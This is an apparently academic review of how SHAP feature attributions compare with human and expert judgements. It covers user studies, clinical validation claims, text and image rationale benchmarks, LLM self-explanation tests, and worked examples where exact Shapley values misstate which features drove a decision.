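Weerts and colleagues don't report how well the students agreed with each other, so there is no upper limit to compare the 0.20 with. For *TabAgent* (2026), three people with two to four years' experience of AI agents independently ranked 15 to 25 features by how useful they were for a shortlisting step performed by a small classifier. Their Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.76, equivalent to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.64 between pairs of annotators. That is much higher than 0.20, but the task was different, so 0.64 is only a rough guide to how closely the students might have agreed.

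### Reviewing alerts with and without SHAP

In the first main experiment, 102 undergraduates on an introductory machine-learning course reviewed a model that used five census features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw only people the model had predicted to be high earners, and judged whether each prediction was right. They always saw the person's details, the model's confidence in that prediction and its average confidence. For ten of these people, they answered first with only this information and then again with a SHAP explanation added.

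The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Because a small study can miss a real difference, Weerts and colleagues also ran a test that ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction. The students reported nearly the same mental effort on a nine-point scale, averaging 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it.

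This design may have hidden a benefit of SHAP, because the students had just answered the same question without it and some may have been reluctant to change their minds.

The students then discussed the cases in groups and wrote 22 reports. They relied mainly on the person's details, followed by the model's confidence. Their use of confidence worried the researchers because confidence scores often don't match how frequently a model is right. When a SHAP explanation fitted their intuitions, the students took it as evidence that the prediction was correct. When it didn't, they typically mentally adjusted the model's confidence. One group thought the model's probability was too low because SHAP showed that a capital gain had reduced it, which made no sense to them. Explanations rarely changed what the students already believed. The groups wrote the reports afterwards, so the reports may not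 accurately describe how the students made their decisions.

The students were therefore judging whether the model was right by whether it agreed with their own intuitions. The second experiment tested whether agreement affected accuracy, using the school data and 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students in computer science or data science who knew the basics of SHAP. Each person reviewed some cases with SHAP and others without it, and a second group had the conditions swapped, so nobody saw the same case twice.

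The researchers again found no significant effect of SHAP on accuracy, but this result is much less precise. If people were right 60% of the time without SHAP, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy with it would run from 42% to 80%. The second experiment therefore adds little to the evidence from the first that SHAP makes no difference.

The estimated effect of agreement was negative, meaning that people did worse on cases where SHAP was closer to the intuitions measured in the pretest (p = 0.026). The researchers did not count this as a real effect because they were running many tests and had set a threshold of 0.005. That seems right, since there were only 14 cases and a few hard ones could produce the pattern. If the effect is real, one explanation is that a false alarm is harder to spot when the model's reasons look sensible. There was also no sign that SHAP helped more in cases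 where it matched intuition (p = 0.61).

### Features that people began to mention

In the second experiment, participants also explained each answer in writing. Weerts and colleagues looked for words that appeared much more often in one condition than in the other, then read the replies. In five of the 14 cases, the explanation seemed to have changed people's reasoning:

| Case | Feature | SHAP value | Mentioned it without SHAP | Mentioned it with SHAP |
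|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | Number of absences | 0.08 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| A4 | Previous failure | 0.05 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| A7 | Higher education | -0.08 | 1 of 17 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| B3 | Number of absences | 0.04 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| B6 | Paid maths classes | -0.01 | 1 of 28 (4%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

The researchers found no case in which people stopped considering a feature because of SHAP. They concluded that large SHAP values can draw attention to features people would otherwise ignore.

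The table probably overstates the effect, because the researchers searched for large differences, some of which will have arisen by chance. The last row also fits their conclusion poorly. The largest SHAP values in this dataset were typically between 0.07 and 0.11, so paid classes, at -0.01, barely affected the prediction. People may mention a feature more often just because it is on the display, or this row may be noise.

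Someone who has seen a SHAP explanation may give different reasons from someone who hasn't. This matters for clinical studies, many of which show doctors the explanation before asking for their opinion.

### Doctors' ratings and SHAP rankings

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia*, asked doctors to rate the features themselves. Cheong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, and Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, asked clinical staff to assess explanations instead.

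| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Had they seen the SHAP results? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 3 paediatricians | Importance of each feature, on a five-point scale | Not stated | 3 features in both top tens |
| Cheong and colleagues | 9 haematologists and laboratory technologists | 18 explanations | Yes | 96.9% approval |
| Algeffari and colleagues | 5 clinicians | Seven statements about SHAP explanations | Yes | Average ratings of 3.60 to 4.60 |

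The pneumonia model used records from 8,464 hospital admissions in Taiwan to predict which children would need intensive care, or die, within 24 hours. It correctly identified about 94% of those children and about 94% of the others. The paediatricians specialised in infectious diseases and had 5, 10 and more than 20 years' experience. Liu and colleagues averaged their ratings and compared the resulting list with the SHAP ranking.

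Cardiovascular disease, neuropsychological disease and lowest systolic blood pressure were in both top tens. Liu and colleagues wrote that the results helped them explain the model "without being accused of using a 'black box'". However, an overlap of three is almost no evidence of agreement. The model had up to 41 features, and two random top tens drawn from 41 features share 2.4 on average and three or more 46% of the time.

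Four of the top five features in the SHAP ranking were missing from the doctors' top ten: lowest pulse, peak temperature, age and lowest diastolic blood pressure. The doctors gave the highest ratings to immunodeficiency, low blood oxygen and solid tumours, but immunodeficiency and solid tumours had very little importance in the model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that early hospital treatment keeps children with weak immune systems out of intensive care. In that case the doctors judged the danger correctly, while the model reflected what usually happens under existing care. A hospital that relied on the model and relaxed its precautions could then put these children at risk. The conditions may instead rank low because they are rare, since a global SHAP ranking averages over all patients. The researchers advise combining the model with clinical judgement for such patients, which is probably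 the most useful result of the comparison.

### Approval of explanations

Cheong and colleagues' system uses a neural network to classify white blood cells in microscope images. Software measures properties such as a cell's size, roundness and colour, and a random forest learns to reproduce the network's classifications from these measurements. SHAP then explains the forest's predictions. Staff saw 18 images, each with a prediction and an explanation, and said whether the explanation aligned with their own reasoning.

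The 96.9% combines "agree" (127 of the 162 answers, or 78.4%) and "somewhat agree" (30 answers). The other five answers were disagreements. Three of those concerned a single image, which the staff thought showed a different type of cell from the one in the label. They were objecting to the classification, which suggests that the survey measured agreement with the prediction as well as with its explanation. The network was right more than 99% of the time, so most of the explanations accompanied predictions that the staff would have accepted anyway.

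The study also did not compare the explanations with wrong ones. A haematologist might approve of "small, round cell with a round nucleus" for a lymphocyte because that is what lymphocytes look like, whatever the network used. The forest gave the same answer as the network 98.9% of the time, but it may have used different evidence. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out that the network relies partly on shortcuts in its training images.

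The researchers could have compared SHAP's feature rankings with those of haematologists, who had ranked the features by importance for each cell type. Instead, they used the haematologists' rankings only to decide which features to remove before retraining the forest. After they removed the five highest-ranked features, the share of basophils (one type of white blood cell) that the forest recognised fell from 97% to 47%, while the share of lymphocytes fell only from 100% to 98%. This shows that the experts' features carry information about most cell types, but not whether SHAP would have ranked them in the same order. The researchers also did not report what happens when five other features are removed.

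Algeffari and colleagues trained models on 233 patients at one hospital to classify whether their diabetes was in remission after weight-loss surgery. Asked whether the role of weight regain, body mass index and blood sugar fitted clinical experience, five clinicians gave an average rating of 4.60. They gave lower ratings for how easy the two SHAP charts were to interpret, at 3.60 and 3.80. One endocrinologist warned that clinicians without data-science training might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect. The researchers describe the panel as too small to support conclusions about adoption.

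Approval surveys can also serve a different goal, testing whether people understand an explanation. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) describes structured assessments of how well 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, understood SHAP values and how useful they found them. Such results can help a hospital decide how to present explanations.

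### From "it matches" to "it reasons soundly"

Algeffari and colleagues call their SHAP analysis a "model validation mechanism" because they consider a model consistent with clinical knowledge more plausible than one built on weak correlations. But they defined remission as an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) below 6.5% without glucose-lowering drugs, and the model's inputs included current HbA1c and drug use. A doctor would find these features sensible because they are part of the definition of remission.

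The researchers acknowledge this and measured its effect using the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random patient in remission above a random patient not in remission (guessing gives 0.5). Removing the variables recorded at the same time as remission lowered the AUC from 0.889 to 0.760. Both figures are rough because the test set had only 23 patients.

One patient's case in the paper also shows how easily people can find a clinical reason for a SHAP value. The patient's blood sugar had a negative SHAP value, meaning it lowered the predicted chance of remission, and the paper attributes this to "persisting hyperglycemia". But the patient's HbA1c was 5.5%, well below the researchers' own threshold for remission.

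In *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, Zhou, Luo and Du (2026) take the same step without consulting any experts. They trained models on 11,692 electrocardiograms (ECGs) to detect thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. SHAP gave high scores to measurements of the part of the heartbeat in which the muscle recovers, especially in the leads on the left side of the chest. Cardiologists already associate changes in these measurements with a thickened heart. They concluded that the SHAP results "validate our models' decision-making processes".

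However, cardiologists had created the labels by reading the same ECGs. A model that learns to reproduce those labels will pick up the signs cardiologists look for, so it would match their knowledge even if those signs were a poor guide to which hearts are thickened. Zhou and colleagues list the lack of heart scans as a limitation because it may have led to some wrong labels, but they do not discuss how it affects their argument from SHAP.

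Their standard for a match was also flexible. They repeated the analysis with measurements from three ECG programs, and each produced a different top feature. Two were well-known signs from the left side of the chest. The third came from a lead that doctors often overlook, and the researchers took this as a hint that the lead may be valuable. They also wrote that the high scores for two voltage measurements, in leads V1 and V5, directly validated two established diagnostic rules, but one of those rules, the Cornell criterion, uses neither lead.

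In *Cardiovascular disease detection*, researchers showed cardiologists a SHAP explanation for a patient at high risk of a heart attack. The cardiologists recognised diabetes and family history as known risk factors and welcomed the model's emphasis on a blood marker of inflammation as an insight. As with the managers who judged their model by its feature importances, hardly any ranking could have made the cardiologists doubt the model.

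Even when a model's most important features really do match those of experts, the model may weight, threshold or combine them differently. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a model that predicts the results of genetic tests used for blood cancers. Its top SHAP features were ones that haematologists often use, such as the patient's age, but its predictions correlated less closely with those of two groups of clinicians than the groups' predictions did with each other. The researchers suggest that the model uses the data differently from a physician.

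If the attribution is faithful, a match with expert judgement shows that the model relies on information that experts consider relevant. This helps rule out some gross faults, such as identifying sick patients by their hospital record number. The evidence is stronger if the experts say in advance which features should matter, in which direction, and what result would count as a failure.

*ECG feature importance rankings* comes closer to this standard. It treats the features in cardiologists' decision rules for three heart conditions as the correct answer and checks which importance methods recover them. SHAP did well, but so did the chi-squared test, which measures how strongly a feature is associated with a diagnosis without using a model. Recovering the cardiologists' features therefore shows that a method can find useful diagnostic information in the data, but not that it can identify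 which of that information a particular model used.

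## Comparisons with human judgement on text and images

A loan application already lists its features, but a film review or a photograph does not. Before comparing SHAP with human judgements on text or images, researchers have to decide what counts as one feature and what input the model should receive when that feature is absent.

### Turning words and pictures into features

Most attribution methods for text treat each token (a word or piece of a word that a language model reads) as a feature, but some studies use other units. *RankSHAP* (Chowdhury, Zick and Allan, 2024), a study of search engines, treated each word stem as one feature, however often it occurred in the query and the passages. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) used whole sentences from transcripts of school lessons, which kept the computation manageable.

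An analyst can remove a word by deleting it, replacing it with a blank placeholder, or swapping in another word. Deletion may leave an odd sentence, and the model may react to the oddness as well as to the missing word. Replacement words can come at random from other texts, much as in the marginal rule, or from a language model that picks words to fit the context, as in the conditional rule.

Lu gives an example of how replacements can mislead. A BERT model classifies the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. To measure what "plot" adds when only "is fun but" is known, the method replaces "confusing" with a substitute, such as "brief", and compares versions with and without "plot". The model gives "plot is fun but brief" a 3% probability of being negative and "practice is fun but brief" a 51% probability. The method therefore calculates that "plot" lowered the probability by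 48 percentage points, although much of the gap comes from the model's output for "practice". Averaging over many random replacements did not fix the problem. The method always found the two most influential words, "confusing" and "fun", but usually ranked "plot" and "but" incorrectly.

For images, software usually groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into segments, which follow the outlines of objects better than a square grid does. An analyst can remove a segment by painting it grey, blurring it or filling it with pixels from elsewhere. Grey patches are rare in training photographs, and because segments follow outlines, a patch can leave the shape of the removed object visible.

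### Choosing among the same image segments

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, had people and SHAP choose from the same segments of each photograph. They used 300 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, covering 50 kinds of object that most people would recognise, such as kimonos and go-karts. Software divided each photograph into 50 segments. Crowd workers saw the photograph with the object's name and clicked the segments that helped them identify the object, starting with the most important.

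Five people judged each photograph. Their ranked lists had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.7 out of 1. This measure gives most weight to the top positions and can compare lists of different lengths. The researchers merged the five lists into one ranking.

They then ran SHAP on three neural networks, all of which had classified every photograph correctly. For Inception-V3, people had also chosen 89% of SHAP's top five segments on easy images and 83% on difficult ones. The figures were 87% and 81% for Inception-ResNet-V2, but only 43% and 44% for VGG19. People marked about 18 of the 50 segments, so if any marked segment counts as a match, random picks would score about 36%, only a little below VGG19.

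Agreement on order was weaker. On a version of Kendall's correlation that gives more weight to the top ranks, the two Inception networks scored between 0.20 and 0.31, and VGG19 scored about 0. Some of this disagreement may not matter, because two neighbouring pieces of the same kimono are nearly interchangeable, but swapping them still lowers a rank correlation. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how far importance would have to move across the image to turn one ranking into the other. On easy images, the distance was 1.5 for Inception-V3, 1.6 for Inception-ResNet-V2 and 2.2 for VGG19.

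Zhang and colleagues concluded that networks closer to human judgement also generalise better, because VGG19 was the least accurate of the three. Three networks are too few to establish this. The paper's accuracy figures also conflict. The results list Inception-V3 as the most accurate, at 80%, but the description of the networks gives it 78.8% and Inception-ResNet-V2 82.2%. By the second set of figures, the most accurate network is not the one closest to human judgement.

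VGG19's low score could mean either that the network relies on the background or that SHAP describes it badly.

### Naming the object as segments appear

To test which segments help people name an object, Zhang and colleagues then showed its segments one at a time to another 309 workers. Some saw them in the order the first group had chosen, and others in the order of the SHAP scores for one of the networks. The workers could guess up to three times after each segment and earned a bonus for needing the fewest segments.

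| Source of the order | Top five segments that people had also chosen (easy images) | Photographs named within five segments | Photographs named in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 33 | 217 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 87% | 62 | 222 |
| Inception-V3 | 89% | 21 | 236 |
| VGG19 | 43% | 16 | 244 |

How closely an order matched people's choices did not predict how much it helped them. The two Inception networks matched people's choices almost equally well, but one led to three times as many early successes as the other. VGG19 matched people's choices least and led to the most successes in total.

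The totals are less reliable than the early counts. For the two Inception networks, SHAP scored only some of the segments, so the researchers showed the rest in random order. They did the same with segments that nobody in the first group had picked. For VGG19, SHAP scored nearly all the segments, which may account for much of VGG19's lead.

The success of the Inception-ResNet-V2 order in the first five segments is harder to dismiss. In the kimono photographs, people picked the kimono, while the networks' top segments also included the faces and hands of the women wearing it. Someone who sees a patch of cloth and then a face can guess that the cloth is clothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may use the surroundings more than they realise, which would fit Nisbett and Wilson's view that people know little about their own judgements.

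Another, simpler explanation is that the first group already knew the object's name and marked the segments that identified it for them. Nobody asked them to choose segments that would help a stranger guess it. Zhang and colleagues say that this instruction might have changed the group's choices, but they avoided it because the networks had not learned to help people guess either.

None of this shows that SHAP was faithful to the networks, because a face may help people name a kimono whether or not the network used the face.

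### Benchmarks built on highlighted words

Comparisons on text have been easier to run at scale because several datasets contain human rationales, the words that annotators marked as the reason for a label. These datasets include the ERASER benchmark (DeYoung et al., 2020) and the hate-speech dataset HateXplain (Mathew et al., 2021). *ferret* (2022) describes software that runs SHAP and other methods and compares their attributions with human rationales. Its version of SHAP uses the Partition approximation, which divides credit between groups of words and then within each group.

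To turn SHAP scores into highlights, *ferret* follows the two benchmarks and takes the top k tokens, where k is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. It then measures their overlap with the human rationale using token F1 and a similar measure. Because k is fixed, even a perfect ranking can score below 1 on a single text. If k is five and a person marked only two words, a perfect ranking has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57.

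*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used average precision, the area measure described earlier, to avoid choosing k. It covered three datasets whose rationales differ greatly in length. The last column below gives the average precision that a random order would get on a text of average length.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Tokens per text | Tokens marked by people | Average precision by chance |
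|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 27 | 5 | 0.28 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is favourable | 835 | 56 | 0.07 |
| Tweet Sentiment Extraction | Whether a tweet is positive, negative or neutral | 21 | 10 | 0.55 |

An average precision of 0.5 would therefore be excellent on the film reviews and worse than chance on the tweets.

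They trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network (LSTM) and BERT on each dataset. To estimate Shapley values, they used Shapley Value Sampling, which samples a fixed number of random word orders. They compared it with other methods, including LIME, occlusion (which hides one word at a time) and several gradient-based methods, which measure how much the output changes when a word's numerical representation changes slightly.

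On BERT, the gradient method InputXGradient agreed best with the human rationales, followed by other gradient methods. Agreement depended heavily on how the researchers combined the hundreds of gradient values for each word, one for each number in its representation. It was high when they took the length of the vector of these values, but when they took the average, it was close to that of models with random weights, or even worse. They think averaging smooths out the differences between words.

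Human highlights also have no sign, so signed Shapley scores can match them less well than an unsigned method, such as one that uses the length of a vector, even when the Shapley scores are correct. Suppose a model scores an empty text at 0, "good" alone at +1, "not" alone at 0 and "not good" at -1. Adding "not" changes the score by 0 if it comes first and by -2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is -1. Adding "good" changes the score by +1 if it comes first and by -1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Someone marking the reason for a negative verdict would probably highlight both words. Only "not" has a nonzero Shapley value, which is a reasonable account of the model.

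Agreement with people was only one of five properties that Atanasova and colleagues scored. The others were faithfulness, how well the scores predicted the model's confidence, and whether similar models and similar texts received similar explanations. These are some of the averages over all five properties for BERT, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Method | e-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
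| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| InputXGradient (vector length) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Shapley Value Sampling was not among the top two methods for any of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and on film reviews with BERT it did worse than random scores. It did well only at predicting the model's confidence, which is unsurprising because Shapley scores are built from changes in the model's output. Sampling also introduces estimation error, which is likely to be greatest for reviews of more than 800 tokens. The benchmark therefore tested a computationally feasible approximation to the Shapley value, and more accurate estimates might have scored higher.

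Attributions for BERT, the best-performing model, agreed with the rationales more than those for the other two models did. Agreement therefore depends partly on the model, so a low score may not be due to the attribution method. High faithfulness did not go with high agreement, or vice versa, and Atanasova and colleagues warn against using one to estimate the other.

Their test also used attributions for the correct label, even when the model had predicted another one. This makes sense for a comparison with people, who marked their reasons for the correct label. For misclassified texts, though, the attributions do not explain the model's prediction.

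### Four Shapley variants against one researcher

These benchmarks scored BERT and older kinds of model. Lu's study also used BERT, and found only weak correlations between four versions of the Shapley value and one researcher's rankings. The correlations with GPT-4's rankings were just as weak, between 0.07 and 0.23. Each correlation is an average over fewer than 90 texts.

Lu had designed two of the four versions to improve on the others. They give more weight to replacement words that leave the model unsure of the label, so that a word like "practice" in the earlier example has less influence. By Lu's tests on the model, this adjustment always made the ranking more faithful. Its effect on agreement with the researcher was mixed:

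| How absent words are filled in | Film reviews: before and after the adjustment | Voice requests: before and after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| At random from other texts | 0.10 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| By a language model, to fit the context | 0.12 → 0.18 | 0.17 → 0.10 |

For the voice requests, the more faithful ranking was further from the researcher's in one case and no closer in the other. The differences are small, and one researcher's rankings are weak evidence for any of them. But a developer who picked the version closest to human judgement would have picked one of the less faithful versions.

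Lu also ran the same tests on the rankings by GPT-4 and the researcher. The two agreed closely about which words mattered, but their rankings were no better than the Shapley versions at identifying the words that influenced BERT. This favours the explanation that BERT uses words differently from people, although the tests have weaknesses.

### Rebuilding a search engine's order

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether attributions help people work out how a search engine ranked passages for a query. A Shapley calculation divides a single number among features, so their method, RankSHAP, converts each ranking into a score that rises when more relevant passages are nearer the top. The score can use the engine's own relevance estimates in place of human ones.

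Thirty people each saw ten sets of five short passages, with a bar chart of word attributions for each set. Without seeing the query, they ranked the passages by importance and guessed what the query was. The charts came from one of five methods, chosen at random, including one that assigned random scores.

| Method behind the chart | Kendall correlation with the engine's order | Similarity of the guessed query to the real one |
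|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| EXS | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| RankLIME | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RankSHAP | 0.56 | 0.69 |

EXS and RankLIME adapt LIME to ranking, and RankingSHAP is an earlier Shapley method. The random charts scored 0.23 rather than 0, which means that people put about 62% of the pairs in the same order as the engine, compared with 78% for RankSHAP. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that people relied on what they already thought about the topics. People can often tell from the passages alone which one a search engine would put first.

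People who saw the same chart had an average correlation of 0.65 with each other, partly because they shared the chart. They could match the engine more closely than they match each other, so 0.65 is not a ceiling, and RankSHAP's covering nearly 80% of the distance from 0.23 to 0.65 doesn't show how close it is to the best possible agreement.

RankSHAP's advantage over random charts is probably real, but its advantage over RankingSHAP is doubtful, because each method had only about 60 sets and chance could easily produce a gap of 0.04. Chowdhury and colleagues also report leads of 19.1% for the ordering task and at least 30.9% for the query task, but in their table the leads over the next-best method are only about 8% and 19%.

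The study measured whether people could use a chart to reconstruct the engine's order. It presents the result as evidence that RankSHAP matches human intuition, but the task is closer to a test of usefulness. Participants did not choose the important words themselves, and they might have picked quite different ones. A group with no chart would also have helped, since a random chart may mislead people and make every other method look better than it is.

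### Insults in right and wrong flags

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined what SHAP shows when a model makes mistakes. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to flag toxic comments on news websites. It classified about 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but only 316 were toxic, so a model that never flagged anything would have been right 92% of the time. RoBERTa flagged 314 comments, 118 of them wrongly, and missed 120 toxic ones.

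When the model correctly flagged a comment, SHAP gave high scores to explicit insults and emotional words. When it wrongly flagged a non-toxic comment, SHAP sometimes put most of the weight on a single trigger, such as a swear word or political jargon. One such comment was a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses".

A reviewer would therefore see a comment with a strong word highlighted whether the flag was correct or incorrect. If the model reacts to strong words whatever the context, a faithful attribution should look similar in both cases. But this similarity limits what the reviewer can learn about whether a flag is correct. About 62% of the flags are correct overall. If SHAP highlighted an insult in 90% of correct flags and 90% of incorrect ones, a flag with a highlighted insult would still have a 62% chance of being correct. If it highlighted an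 insult in 90% of correct flags and 60% of incorrect ones, that chance would rise to 71%.

The highlight does show her where to look, which may save time in a long comment. She can check whether the word is aimed at someone, quoted from someone else or used as a joke, but she still has to make the judgement that the model failed to make. Developers may learn more than she does, because a word that turns up in dozens of wrong flags is a clear sign of what to fix. Neither would learn anything about the missed comments by looking only at flagged ones.

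Dhara and Sheth chose their examples by hand and favoured clear-cut predictions, so their study does not show how common any pattern is. Their summary table describes attributions as spread over several words for correct flags and concentrated on one word for wrong ones, a difference a reviewer could use. But the table does not name the method behind most of its rows, and their text describes SHAP as concentrating on a few words in correct flags too. The unlabelled rows may describe Integrated Gradients, the other method they tested.

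Dhara and Sheth counted a comment as toxic if its toxicity score was at least 0.5, so flagging a comment that scored 0.49 counts as a mistake. Many reviewers might agree with some of these flags. No annotators marked words in this study, so the claim that SHAP's explanations are intuitive is the researchers' own judgement.

### When a language model supplies the reasons

Large language models can state reasons in words, which makes it easy to compare SHAP with a stated reason for every prediction. Two recent studies do this, but neither measures agreement with human judgements.

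AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, gave four open language models financial records and asked them to predict, as a probability, whether Polish companies would go bankrupt, borrowers would repay loans, and finance workers in Hong Kong would let their licences lapse. They then computed SHAP values for the models' answers, which took about 440 model calls for one loan application even with an efficient method.

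In a separate prompt, they named one feature at a time and asked whether its impact on the task would be positive, neutral or negative. They compared the answer with the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values, counting correlations between -0.1 and 0.1 as neutral.

| Model | Answers that matched SHAP | Answers that matched when the model also had to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
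| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |

With three possible answers, guessing would match about 33% of the time. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models are poorly aware of how they make predictions. They call the gain from asking for an explanation consistent. The averages rose, but the match fell in four of the twelve combinations of model and task.

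The test does not support so strong a conclusion. The question gave only the feature's name, with no case or earlier prediction, so a model could answer it from general knowledge of lending without describing how it makes its own predictions. AlMarri and colleagues think the answers reflect associations with words such as "cash" and "profit", and suggest hiding the feature names to test this. "Positive impact" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that a feature raises the probability or that it is useful for the task.

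The SHAP estimates are also uncertain. They used four random orders of the features and five background cases, and some of the models could barely do the tasks. On licences, two of the four models ranked people worse than chance, so their SHAP directions may mostly reflect noise. The low match therefore shows that the answers and the estimates differ, but not which is further from what the models did.

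Bueno and colleagues used transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. Experts had rated the quality of the teacher's feedback in each 15-minute stretch from 1 to 7. The researchers trained eight smaller language models, including BERT, to predict the ratings and used SHAP to find the ten sentences that most influenced each prediction. They also asked nine larger language models to list the ten most influential sentences in the same transcripts.

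The two lists shared only one or two sentences on average, with a Jaccard similarity (the share of all the listed sentences that were on both lists) of 0.085. In a transcript of 150 sentences, two random lists of ten would share 0.7 sentences on average. The lists also ranked the shared sentences in very different orders, with a Spearman correlation of 0.062. Both methods mostly chose the teacher's sentences (74.0% for SHAP and 79.5% for the larger models), which Bueno and colleagues found encouraging. But teachers spoke 69.9% of the sentences in the test transcripts, so a random selection would have included nearly as many of them.

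SHAP described the smaller trained models, but the lists came from the larger ones. If the two kinds of model rely on different sentences, low overlap would be expected even if both explanations were perfectly accurate.

Deleting the sentences selected by SHAP changed the trained models' scores more than deleting those selected by the larger models, so the researchers conclude that SHAP is more faithful. The changes were tiny, though, at most about 0.03 points per sentence on the seven-point scale. The trained models were also hardly better than always guessing the same middle rating, with an average error of 0.96 to 1.00 points compared with 0.96 for the constant guess. SHAP may have identified the sentences that affected these models' scores, but the models had learned little about good feedback.

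GPT-4's rankings came close to those of Lu's researcher, but that comparison used one person's judgements of short reviews and requests. It is weak evidence that the larger models' lists would match the sentences an experienced teacher would pick from 15 minutes of classroom talk. The lesson dataset contains no human marks on individual sentences, and Bueno and colleagues propose collecting them for some of the transcripts as a next step.

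## When the Shapley ranking misstates what drove a decision

A Shapley ranking can mislead even when every score is exact. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a family of tiny models in which this happens, one of which is easy to work through by hand.

Suppose a bank's model sets an arrangement fee, f, from two independent yes/no features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. x1 is 1 if the customer chose a flat fee, and x2 is 1 if she already banks there. The flat fee is 1, so f is 1 whenever x1 is 1. Without the flat fee, new customers pay 4 (f(0,0) = 4) and existing customers pay nothing (f(0,1) = 0). The case to explain is (1,1), an existing customer on the flat fee, who pays 1.

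| Known features | Cases that match | Their outputs | Average, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 4, 0, 1, 1 | 1.5 |
| x1 only | (1,0), (1,1) | 1, 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | (0,1), (1,1) | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

Each feature joins first in one order and second in the other, so its Shapley value is the average of two contributions:

φ₁ = ½(1 − 1.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = −0.25 + 0.25 = 0

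φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 1.5) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.5 + 0 = −0.5

The scores add up to −0.5, the difference between her fee and the average fee, as local accuracy requires. But being on the flat fee determines the output by itself, and it scores zero. Being an existing customer gets the full −0.5, even though it makes no difference to anyone on the flat fee.

The features are independent, so the marginal and conditional rules agree, and the result is not caused by sampling error or by credit being assigned to unused correlated features. The distortion can also be arbitrarily large. In the general version, f(0,0) is 1 − 6α and f(0,1) is 1 + 2α, which gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of α for any α. The fee example uses α = −0.5.

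### Contributions that cancel

The flat fee scores zero because its effects cancel out. Choosing it lowers the expected fee by 0.5 when the bank knows nothing else about the customer, and raises it by 0.5 when the bank knows the customer is an existing one. The word "good" in "not good" scored zero for the same reason.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example in which one feature acts as a switch. In loan terms, the model approves an employed applicant if she passes a payslip check, and approves anyone else who passes a savings check. If all combinations of the three features are equally likely, an employed applicant who would pass both checks has Shapley values of 0 for being employed, 0.375 for the payslip check and 0.125 for the savings check.

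Learning that she is employed raises her expected chance of approval by 0.25 if only the payslip result is already known, and lowers it by 0.25 if only the savings result is known. In the other orders it changes nothing, so the Shapley value for employment is zero. An overseer who took this to mean that employment played no part would miss the feature that determined which check the model used.

Averaging absolute scores over many applicants doesn't fix this, because the cancelling happens within each applicant's score before the absolute value is taken. Over all eight possible applicants, the mean absolute score is 0.25 for each of the two checks and 0.125 for employment. The global ranking therefore puts employment last, even though it is the only feature the model uses for every applicant.

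### Relevant features

Showing that such scores are wrong requires an independent definition of which features mattered, and Huang and Marques-Silva take theirs from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A sufficient set is an "abductive explanation" if dropping any feature from it would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

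Equivalently, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a group of features whose values could be changed to alter the prediction, and no smaller part of that group would be enough. In the fee example, changing x1 alone is enough, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. x2 is irrelevant for this customer, but it matters a great deal for people who did not choose the flat fee.

Huang and Marques-Silva then computed exact Shapley values for all 65,536 functions that take four yes/no features and give a yes/no output. Each function has 16 possible inputs.

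| What went wrong in at least one case | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature had a nonzero score | 99.7% |
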